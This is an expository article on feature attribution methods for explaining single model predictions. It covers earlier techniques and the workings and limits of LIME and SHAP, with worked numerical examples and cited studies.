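# LIME, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SHAP: how feature attribution methods work and why they are still used

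## What feature attribution is and what it measures

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. An attribution method takes one input and the model's output for it, and gives each part of the input, called a feature, a number for how much it contributed to that output. Features can be columns of a table, words in a document, or pixels or patches of an image. A positive number means the feature pushed the output up, and a negative number means it pushed the output down. "Attribution" can refer to the number for one feature or to the full list of numbers. Four methods that appeared between February 2016 and May 2017 became the standard tools: LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), Integrated Gradients and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

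*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of a model that estimates a Titanic passenger's chance of survival from sex, age group and ticket class. The estimate is 32% before the model has any details about the passenger, and 67% for one adult woman in third class. The attribution divides that rise among the three features. Being female raised the estimate, travelling in third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

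Such lists can expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, mentions a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome. A model that exploits the ID will score well on test data from the same source but fail on new patients. The fault is hard to notice from inputs and predictions alone, but an attribution would list the ID among the reasons for the prediction.

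### Explaining one prediction

Feature attribution treats a trained model as a fixed function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a score f(x), such as the probability that a borrower will default. An image classifier returns a separate score for each class. The user has to choose which score to explain, because the pixels that count towards "dog" in a photograph usually differ from those that count towards "cat".

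The features in an explanation can differ from the numbers that enter the model. A text classifier may work on long vectors that encode each word, and an image classifier on three colour values per pixel, but neither means much to a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore score simpler units, the presence or absence of a word or of a "superpixel" (a contiguous patch of similar pixels).

A linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, has one weight per feature, and those weights describe its behaviour on every input. Complex models have no such summary, but Lundberg and Lee (2016) pointed out in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* that the relationships between features and output become easier to describe for a single prediction. All four methods explain single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter across the whole model may not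 matter for a given input, and vice versa. A credit model might rely on income for most applicants and still reject one of them because of a recent missed payment, so an explanation of that rejection would give a poor picture of the model in general.

Attribution is also narrower than interpretability and causal effect, though people often confuse it with both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), reserves "interpretability" for how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. A model can be opaque in that sense and still have attributions. The survey also separates attribution from causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and studies rarely state those assumptions.

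Attribution methods differ in the access to the model they require. Some need only black-box access, which means the user can only feed inputs to the model and read its outputs. These methods work on any kind of model, including one that a company offers only as an online service. Other methods need the gradient, the list of slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ that measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. If the slope for a feature is 3, raising that feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. For a neural network, backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the slopes in one backward pass from the output to the input. The gradient is useless for a model built from decision trees, because the output changes in steps and the slope is zero almost everywhere.

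### Slope, removal and share

The "importance" of a feature can mean several things, and much of the confusion about attribution comes from mixing them up. It can mean the slope, which is how sensitive the output is to a small change in the feature, starting from this input. It can mean the removal effect, which is how much the output changes when the feature is removed. It can also mean the feature's share, which is the part of the output credited to that feature, where the shares of all features have to add up to the whole.

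Most models cannot run with a feature missing, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the SHAP paper, so removing a feature means replacing its value with something else. One common solution is a baseline, a single reference input that represents "no information", such as an all-black image. Another is to average over background data, a set of inputs that often comes from the training examples. Shares also need a reference, because they divide up the difference between the prediction and the reference output. The requirement that they add up to exactly this difference is called completeness.

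In a linear model, a feature's slope, the effect of resetting it to its baseline value, and its share of the output can each be worked out from the others. For example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ has an output of 8 at the input (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The slope for x₁ is 3, and multiplying it by the feature's distance from the baseline, 2, gives 6. Setting x₁ back to 0 also lowers the output by 6, and x₁'s share of the output is 6, with the remaining 2 going to x₂.

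Neural networks break the link. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, show this with a network of one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

In the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common building block of neural networks that returns its argument if positive and 0 otherwise. At the reference x = 0, the output is 1 − 1 = 0. The output rises by the same amount as x until it reaches 1 at x = 1, and then stays there. At the input x = 2, the curve is flat, so the slope is 0. Setting x back to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so the removal effect is 1. Since x is the only feature, its share is also 1. A user who took the slope for importance would conclude that the only input had no effect on the output.

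The slope correctly measures the effect of small changes. It fails as a measure of contribution because a network can saturate, which means that once the evidence is sufficient, a little more or less of it makes no difference. For example, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contained both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they display, gradient-based scores missed GATA altogether, although the network needed it to tell the classes apart.

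A feature's removal effect and its share of the result can differ only when there are two or more features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the logical expression "1 OR 1", whose value is 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1 because the other value suffices. Both removal effects are therefore 0, so they don't account for any of the result. The calculation of shares starts with both values hidden. Three of the four equally likely combinations of 0 and 1 make the expression true, so the expected result is 3/4. Revealing either value first raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each value's share is 1/8, and the two shares add up to the 1/4 difference between 3/4 and 1. A feature's average contribution over all orders in which the features could be revealed is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory.

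Removing features one at a time undercounts those that duplicate each other, but it can also overcount those that work only together. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so the removal effects sum to 2, although the output is only 1 above the baseline. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, which add up to 1.

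The same example shows that the shares are relative to a reference, so an attribution is incomplete unless its reference is stated. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, x₁ already has its final value and all the credit goes to x₂. Sarpong and Commey call both results valid because they address different comparison questions.

### The tools that existed by 2016

Each of these notions already had methods built on it when the four standard tools arrived.

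*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) brought slopes into wide use for images. Its saliency map scores each pixel by the size of the slope of the class score with respect to that pixel, using the largest value across the three colour channels. The reasoning was that a complicated function is roughly linear close to any one input, and the weights of a linear model show which inputs matter. One backward pass produces the whole map. But slopes vanish where the network saturates. The maps also do little to distinguish one class from another. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that fine-grained gradient pictures for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph were nearly identical.

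Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tests the importance of part of an image by removing it. They slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". Occlusion needs only black-box access and its results are easy to understand, but it is slow because the network must run again for every position of the square. It also misses duplicated evidence, just as removing either input from "1 OR 1" leaves the output unchanged. The filler can also vary, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version that uses random pixel values instead of grey.

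*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping, which divides a class score among the regions of an image. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image with learned filters and produce a grid of responses for each filter. If the network averages each grid and computes the class score as a weighted sum of the averages, the score splits exactly into one contribution per grid position. Few networks of the time had this form, so Zhou and colleagues removed the final layers of existing networks and retrained them on 1.3 million images. The method therefore explained the modified networks, which in most cases were one to two percentage points less accurate than the originals. AlexNet's error rate rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, and fell to 44.9% only after they added two new layers.

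Layer-wise relevance propagation leaves the network unchanged. It starts from the output score and works backwards, layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs so that the total stays constant. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines the method by such constraints rather than by a formula, so different algorithms with different results can qualify. Shrikumar and colleagues later showed that in networks built from ReLUs and similar units, a basic version reduces to multiplying each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, so it has the same problem with flat regions.

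*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) proposes DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes these differences backwards instead of slopes. In a two-feature network where the output falls from 0.5 at the reference to 0.1 while both slopes are 0, DeepLIFT assigns a third of the fall to one feature and two thirds to the other. The version in that paper needs only one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation can both give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, because the networks are wired differently. That is a serious defect in a method meant to explain what a model does with its inputs, but a lesser one in a method meant to describe the model's internal workings.

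Shapley values were in use for feature attribution by 2010 and required only black-box access to the model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that their way of dividing a prediction among features matched the Shapley value, and Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, applied similar ideas to opaque decision systems. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require considering every coalition, meaning every subset of features treated as present while the others are treated as absent. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, and twenty have more than a million. Both groups therefore used random sampling, which makes the calculation feasible but leaves some error in the result.

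### The four standard methods

In 2016, a practitioner could choose between fast tools that worked only on neural networks and tools that worked on any model but had to run it many times. This trade-off remained with the four newer methods. LIME fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the input features. Both can work from the model's outputs alone. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, and Grad-CAM uses gradients to locate the image regions that support a class.

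The four methods' scores measure different things. SHAP and Integrated Gradients produce shares that satisfy completeness, up to approximation error. LIME's weights are closer to the effects of removing features, averaged over many partial deletions, and need not add up to the prediction. Grad-CAM's scores are based on gradients and indicate only relative strength. The computing requirements below come from the original papers. For LIME, the number of model runs is a better guide than the timings, which reflect 2016 hardware.

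| Method | First posted | Authors | Access needed | What receives a score | Rough cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | February 2016 | Ribeiro and colleagues | Black-box | Words, superpixels, table columns | Thousands of model runs: under 3 seconds for a 1,000-tree random forest, about 10 minutes for a large image network |
| Grad-CAM | October 2016 | Selvaraju and colleagues | Gradients and internal activations of a convolutional network | Coarse image regions, for example a 14 × 14 grid | One forward pass and part of one backward pass |
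| Integrated Gradients | March 2017 | Sundararajan and colleagues | Gradients | Every input number, usually summed per pixel or word | 20 to 300 gradient computations, up to 1,000 for a translation model |
| SHAP | May 2017 | Lundberg and Lee | Black-box for the general version; model internals for faster ones | Table columns, words, superpixels | Doubles with each added feature if exact; sampling or model-specific shortcuts reduce it |

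## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME explains a prediction by making thousands of altered copies of the input, running the model on each copy, and fitting a linear model to the outputs. The weights of this linear model, called a surrogate model, serve as the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues require the surrogate to behave like the original model near the input, which they call local fidelity, and to be simple enough for a person to read.

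### The procedure

Suppose a classifier gives the review "great food but slow service" a high probability of being positive. LIME explains that output in six steps:

1. Write the input as a list of components that a reader can understand, such as the distinct words of a text or the superpixels of an image. The review becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), where each 1 means that a word is present.
2. Make altered copies by turning a random selection of the ones into zeros. The copy (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) stands for "great food service". In an image, a zero stands for a greyed-out superpixel.
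3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Select K components with the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty relaxes, components enter the regression one after another, and LIME keeps K of them.
6. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, using only those K components. The fitted weights are the explanation.

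In symbols, the explanation of input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the original model, g is a candidate surrogate from a class G of simple models, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. The class G could contain decision trees, but the paper uses linear models, g(z′) = w · z′, with the loss

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

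The sum runs over the copies. Each copy appears twice in it, as a list of ones and zeros z′ and as the corresponding text or image z that goes into the model. The weight comes from an exponential kernel,

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel's width. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02. The complexity term Ω is 0 for a surrogate with at most K non-zero weights and infinite for any other. Minimising the whole expression exactly is intractable, so steps 5 and 6 approximate the solution.

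According to its documentation, the LIME software package differs from the paper in some ways. By default, it uses ridge regression for the final fit, which adds a small penalty on large weights. If the user asks for six or fewer features, the package selects them by adding one at a time. Otherwise, it fits a model to all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. The Lasso remains an option for selecting features. The default number of copies is 5,000 for texts and tables and 1,000 for images.

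### Two features that work only together

In the earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ outputs 1 only if both features are present, as they are in the input being explained. There are only four possible copies, and no linear surrogate can match the model on all of them. The table gives the best fits, first with all four copies counting equally and then with copies further from the original counting less.

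| Features present | Model output | Surrogate, equal weights | Weight of the copy in the second fit | Surrogate, second fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.89 |
| First only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.44 |

With equal weights, each feature scores 0.5 and the intercept is −0.25. In the second fit, each feature scores 0.67 and the intercept is −0.44.

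The scores rose by a third because of the kernel alone, since the model and the input stayed the same. In general, if each missing feature multiplies a copy's weight by r, both scores equal 1/(1 + r). As r approaches 0, the scores approach 1, which is the effect of removing each feature on its own. The scores therefore average over many combinations of removed features when the kernel is wide, and reflect the removal of a single feature from the intact input when it is very narrow.

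The scores also need not sum to the change in the model's output when both features are removed. That change is a drop of 1. The equal-weight scores happen to sum to 1, but those from the second fit sum to 1.33. Neither surrogate reproduces the original prediction, giving 0.75 and 0.89 where the model gives 1. This is because least squares minimises the error over all the copies together, without forcing the surrogate through the original point. Completeness would require a special kernel, which Lundberg and Lee later derived for SHAP.

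### What the scores estimate

In the equal-weight fit, each score is the average output of the copies that contain the feature minus the average output of those that lack it. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that the same holds for images in general when the kernel is wide and the number of copies is large. They write the score of a patch as

2 (E[f | patch present] − E[f])

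where E is an average over the random copies. The two-feature example gives 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5, as before.

The formula also implies that evidence spread over several patches gets lower scores. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of some shape is bright. If the shape lies within one patch, that patch scores about 1, but if it spreads over p patches, each scores about 1/2^(p−1), which is 0.25 for three patches and 0.002 for ten. Runs of the software on handwritten digits matched these values. The total score also falls, from 1 for a single patch to 0.02 for ten, although the detector outputs 1 in both cases. The size of a score therefore depends partly on how the software divides the image, so comparing sizes between images is risky.

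Scores also depend on what replaces a removed patch. The paper used grey, but the software by default fills the patch with its own average colour. A patch of nearly uniform colour therefore barely changes when it is "removed", so its score can be near zero even if the model relies on it.

The results for text are more reassuring. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) showed that if a model only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0. They also tried a rule that checks whether a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". Those three words received high scores and the rest scored close to zero. TF-IDF is a common encoding that gives more weight to words that are frequent in a document and rare elsewhere. For linear models on TF-IDF values, each word's score is roughly 1.36 times the product of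 its coefficient and its TF-IDF value, so LIME ranks the words correctly, though the scale is arbitrary.

LIME's scores are also linear in the model, so if a model is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of their explanations, up to sampling noise. This makes the theory useful for random forests, which average many decision trees. For smooth image models, Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's scores come close to those of Integrated Gradients summed over each patch. These guarantees rule out gross errors for models simple enough to analyse on paper, but they do not show how well a linear surrogate describes a deep network.

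### How the tabular version differs

A user can delete a word from a text or cover a patch of an image, but a table column such as income always holds some value. The LIME paper describes the method for text and images, and the software handles tables differently. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the software's default behaviour for tables.

The software first divides each numerical column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for every column and draws a value inside it from a truncated normal distribution, whose mean and spread come from the training data in that bin. The surrogate receives a 1 for a column if the copy's value is in the same bin as the original's, and a 0 otherwise. "Absent" therefore means that the value is in a different bin, and the explanation refers to ranges,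 for example that a value between 1.5 and 7.8 raised the prediction. If the user turns binning off, the software draws values around each column's average unless asked to centre them on the original.

The software draws each column separately, so the copies don't preserve correlations between columns. With a table of employees, some copies would describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience, and the surrogate would learn partly from the model's output on such cases.

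The bins also affect the scores directly. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its average value in the bin containing the case being explained and its average over the other bins. For example, if a feature has a coefficient of 1 and values spread evenly from −10 to 10, a case with the value 1 scores 3.33 with four bins and 0 with five. With four, the case falls in the bin from 0 to 5, which averages 2.5, while the other three average −0.83. With five, it falls in the bin from −2 to 2, and both that bin and the other four average 0. In their experiment with ten features, moving from four bins to five brought every score close to zero. This dependence on whether the number of bins is odd or even is harder to defend than the zero score itself, which is defensible for a middling value because such a value does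 not move the output away from its average.

Two cases that fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's outputs for them differ. A small change that moves a case across a bin boundary can change its explanation considerably. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that a column the model does not use scores zero, again apart from noise.

### Tests in the original paper

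Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by applying it to models they could inspect directly. They trained logistic regression and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten words per review. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of the words the model used, on average, for both types of model and both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. This supports LIME's approach of deleting random combinations of words.

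The test conditions favoured LIME in some respects. Both models worked directly on words, so the surrogate and the model had the same features. The test measured recall, the share of relevant words found, so including irrelevant words did not lower the score. Another test included models that are hard to interpret, such as a random forest of 1,000 trees trained on word embeddings. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and checked whether a simulated user could tell from the explanation which predictions depended on them. LIME did better than the three alternatives on every model.

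The paper's best-known text example comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 posts to online discussion groups. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, learned to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are parts of message headers and have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" still helped the classifier because it appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

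Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the classifier on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, where such headers don't help. Its accuracy fell to 57.3%, a little better than guessing. A second classifier, trained after they removed many of the misleading words, scored lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Someone choosing by accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts would have picked the worse classifier. This is strong evidence that LIME can reveal a fault, because the word counts and the web pages both confirm the fault independently of LIME. The paper's study of husky and wolf photographs makes a similar point with images.

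### Submodular pick

A single explanation can show that "Posting" mattered for one post, but judging the whole classifier requires several. Submodular pick (SP-LIME) chooses which explanations to show a person who has time for only B of them.

The method first explains many inputs and puts the absolute scores in a table W, with a row for each input i and a column for each feature j. The importance of a feature is

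Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

so features that matter in many explanations rank highest. The coverage of a set of inputs is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each feature counts only once, and a second explanation with the same words adds nothing.

Suppose "Posting" has importance 3, "Host" 2, "God" 1.5 and "church" 1. Post A's explanation contains "Posting" and "Host", which total 5. Post B's contains "Posting" and "God" (4.5), and post C's contains "God" and "church" (2.5). The method picks A first. B would then add only 1.5, because post A already covers "Posting", while C would add 2.5. The method therefore picks C next, even though B has the higher total.

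Finding the best set exactly is computationally hard. But coverage is submodular, meaning that an input adds less coverage the more inputs the set already holds. Because of this, repeatedly adding the input that increases coverage most always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on pairs of random forests trained with ten artificial features that correlated with the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. The two forests in each pair were almost equally accurate on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. A simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest that relied on such features less. LIME with submodular pick identified the better forest more often than any other combination of explanation and selection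 methods, and its advantage over randomly chosen explanations was largest when the user saw only a few.

With the package's default settings, the method explains 1,000 inputs to select five, which takes about five million model runs for text or tables. It also needs features that mean the same thing in every input. Words meet this requirement, but a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, and the paper does not resolve this problem for images.

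### Which neighbourhood counts as local

Unlike a slope, which is defined exactly at a single point, a neighbourhood has a size and a shape that neither the model nor the input determines. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat the distribution of the copies as one of the hidden assumptions on which an attribution depends. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the difficulty of choosing the kernel's width. If the kernel is too wide, a simple surrogate has to approximate the model over a large region, which fails for complicated models. If it is too narrow, nearly all the copies with non-negligible weight have the same surrogate inputs, which leaves too little variation to fit the surrogate.

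The default neighbourhoods are large. In the tabular version, every mismatched bin multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor, as in the two-feature example, and the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. A copy that differs from the original in every column therefore still gets 41% of the weight of a perfect match, however many columns there are. With four bins per column, the average copy differs from the original in three quarters of its columns. For images, each patch has a 50% chance of being removed. Nearly all copies of an image with 72 patches therefore lack between a third and two thirds of them, and the surrogate is fitted to almost no images that closely resemble the original.

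*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) shows how the sampling range can change LIME's answer. The researchers generated data with eight features. The first three split the cases into six groups, and within each group a different set of three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and used LIME to explain one case per group. In several groups, LIME mostly reported the features that separated the groups and missed those that mattered inside the group. When the researchers drew the copies for one of these cases from a range ten times narrower, LIME found its three local features. Both answers describe real patterns in the data, but a user would be wrong to read the default output as local.

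The shape of the neighbourhood can also make LIME's scores misleading. The tabular kernel counts mismatched bins and ignores how far apart the values are. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree model on a function that was flat except for one bump. When a case far from the bump shared a bin with it in one column, LIME gave that column a high score, although the model's output was constant around that case. They add that such coincidences become rarer as the number of columns grows.

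A different width can also remove a feature from the explanation or reverse its sign. *Explaining the Explainer* applied a simplified tabular LIME to the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that had no effect. At a width of 1, the scores were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes have the same size. At a width of 0.53, the second score vanished. A later analysis by the same researchers showed that this does not happen with the software's own kernel, where the width has no effect on the scores of a linear model. The width does affect the scores of non-linear models, and in a model of wine data it changed the sign of a score. Mardaoui and Garreau saw the same in text, where the word "came" counted against a prediction at a width of 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

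The quality of the fit does not settle which kernel width to use either. The software reports R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate captures. In the two-feature example, R² is 0.67 with equal weights and 0.80 in the second fit, and it approaches 1 as the kernel narrows, so choosing the width with the best fit would always favour the narrowest kernel. A low R² is still a useful warning that a linear surrogate does not describe the model in the chosen neighbourhood.

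Ribeiro and colleagues conceded in 2016 that some models have no faithful linear explanation because they are highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the result to the user. They also left open how many copies are enough, which matters because repeated runs on the same input can give different scores. Some explanations also can't be expressed as a list of present and absent patches. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no such list can express this because the tone is in every patch.

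LIME has many variants. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists versions for graph networks, survival models and health records collected over time, as well as versions that divide images differently or allow for local non-linearity.

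## SHAP: dividing a prediction by Shapley values

SHAP divides a prediction among the input's features by the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out what a group earns together. The amount divided is the difference between the prediction and a base value, the model's expected output when none of the features are known. Other researchers had already applied the rule to predictions. Lundberg and Lee argued that no other additive method meets a short list of requirements, and showed that a regression like LIME's can estimate Shapley values with a different kernel.

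### Orders of arrival

How much a feature changes the output depends on which features the model already has. The Shapley value therefore averages this change over every order in which the features could be added.

*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a commentary by Aaron Fisher, gives a hypothetical example. An analyst uses three facts about a health-care worker to estimate the probability that the worker has COVID-19. The worker has no dry cough, has a fever and has a positive nasal swab. The estimate is 0.10 with none of the facts and 0.98 with all three. The table shows how much each fact moves the estimate in each of the six orders in which the analyst can add them.

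| Order of arrival | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, fever, swab | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.83 |
| Cough, swab, fever | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.88 |
| Fever, cough, swab | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.83 |
| Fever, swab, cough | −0.01 | +0.10 | +0.79 |
| Swab, cough, fever | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.86 |
| Swab, fever, cough | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.86 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.033 | +0.072 | +0.842 |

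The fever adds 0.10 if it comes first but only 0.03 right after the swab, because the estimate is already close to 1 by then. Every row adds up to 0.88, the difference between 0.98 and 0.10, so the averages also add up to 0.88, apart from rounding.

The usual formula groups the orders by which features come before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

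Here N is the set of all M features, S is a coalition without feature i, and v is the value function, which gives the model's output for each coalition. The features in S can be added in |S|! orders before feature i, and the remaining features in (M − |S| − 1)! orders after it. Multiplying these two counts and dividing by M!, the number of orders of all the features, gives the share of orders in which feature i is added just after S. With three features, that share is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one feature and 1/3 for the coalition of two. The fever's score is 0.10/3 + 0.10/6 + 0.03/6 + 0.05/3, or 0.072 as before.

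### How people divide the credit

Lundberg and Lee compared the scores with the judgement of people who could see how a simple model worked. Their first model was a sickness score of 5 for a patient with exactly one of two symptoms, fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. When a patient has both, whichever symptom is counted first raises the score by 5, and the other lowers it by 3. Each symptom's Shapley value is the average of these changes, (5 − 3)/2 = 1.

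Thirty people recruited online divided the 2 points between the symptoms. In a companion study, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 quiz questions correctly. The profit depended only on the highest score. The first man adds $5 if he arrives before the second and $1 if he arrives after him, so his Shapley value is $3. The second man's is $2 and the third man's is 0. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods they tested. Their charts show only the most common answer, not how many people gave it.

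The sickness score is a weak test. The two symptoms play identical roles, so anyone who halves the 2 points gets the Shapley values. The score of 5 for one symptom alone doesn't affect the result. Even if it were 50, each symptom's Shapley value would still be 1. The profit question is more informative because an even split, $1.67 for each man, would not match the Shapley values.

Two later studies have the same limitation as the sickness score. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) asked 34 people to divide a rise in risk from 20 to 80 between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is the Shapley answer. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), the consensus among 33 people matched the Shapley values in all 12 scenarios. But fever and cough were interchangeable in every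 model, and the only other symptom, headache, had no effect.

People divide rewards less like Shapley values when the players' roles are less equal. In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, d'Eon and Larson (2020) had about 75 people in each of two experiments divide 60 pieces of gold among three players of a video game. In one game, players A and B could each earn 10 alone and C nothing, while the pairs AB, AC and BC could earn 30, 40 and 10. The Shapley values are 30, 15 and 15, because C is valuable as a partner for A. Most people's answers for this type of game lay between an equal split and 30, 30 and 0, which suggests they looked mainly at what each player could earn alone. Many also gave gold to players who added nothing to any group.

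An earlier experiment, reported in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2022), gave results closer to the theory. A mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value described impartial observers' divisions well. But nobody could earn anything alone in the experiment's games, so the pattern that d'Eon and Larson found could not appear.

Generosity towards a weak player doesn't apply to a model's inputs, so these results are not direct evidence against SHAP, but they weaken the claim that Shapley values match human intuition in general. Agreement with Shapley values would also be weak evidence about how people read the scores in practice, because the participants knew the whole model and most users of SHAP don't.

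### The uniqueness argument

The main argument for Shapley values is mathematical. Lundberg and Lee start from four premises:

1. **Additive form.** The explanation is a function g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M, where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Each feature therefore gets a single number.
2. **Local accuracy.** With all the features of the input present, g equals the prediction. If φ₀ is the output with every feature absent, this is completeness.
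3. **Missingness.** A feature that is already absent from the input scores 0.
4. **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature's contribution to every coalition grows or stays the same, the feature's score does not fall.

They conclude that, for a given value function, only the Shapley values satisfy all four properties. LIME has the additive form, but its usual scores are not Shapley values, so they must violate local accuracy or consistency.

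Consistency is the least obvious of the premises, and Saabas's method for decision trees shows what goes wrong without it. At each split on an input's path down the tree, the method credits the change in expected output to the feature used for that split. Lundberg and colleagues compare two small trees, assuming a quarter of the data falls into each combination of fever and cough. The scores below are calculated from their description for a patient with both symptoms.

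| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both symptoms | 80 | 90 |
| Output with cough only | 0 | 10 |
| Output with fever only, or neither | 0 | 0 |
| Average output | 20 | 25 |
| First split in the tree | Fever | Cough |
| Saabas scores (fever, cough) | 20, 40 | 40, 25 |
| Shapley values (fever, cough) | 30, 30 | 30, 35 |

Model B gives cough an extra 10 points, but cough's Saabas score drops from 40 to 25 because cough has moved to the top of the tree. Cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

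The underlying theorem comes from game theory. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient (complete), strongly monotonic (consistent) and symmetric, meaning that it treats interchangeable players alike. His proof breaks any value function into simple parts, each worth a fixed amount if all members of some group are present and zero otherwise. In each part, completeness and symmetry force the members to share the amount equally, and players outside the group get nothing. Young then extends the result to sums of parts by induction. For example, the sickness score adds 5 for fever, adds 5 for cough and subtracts 8 if both are present. Each symptom gets its own 5 and half of the −8, for a total of 1.

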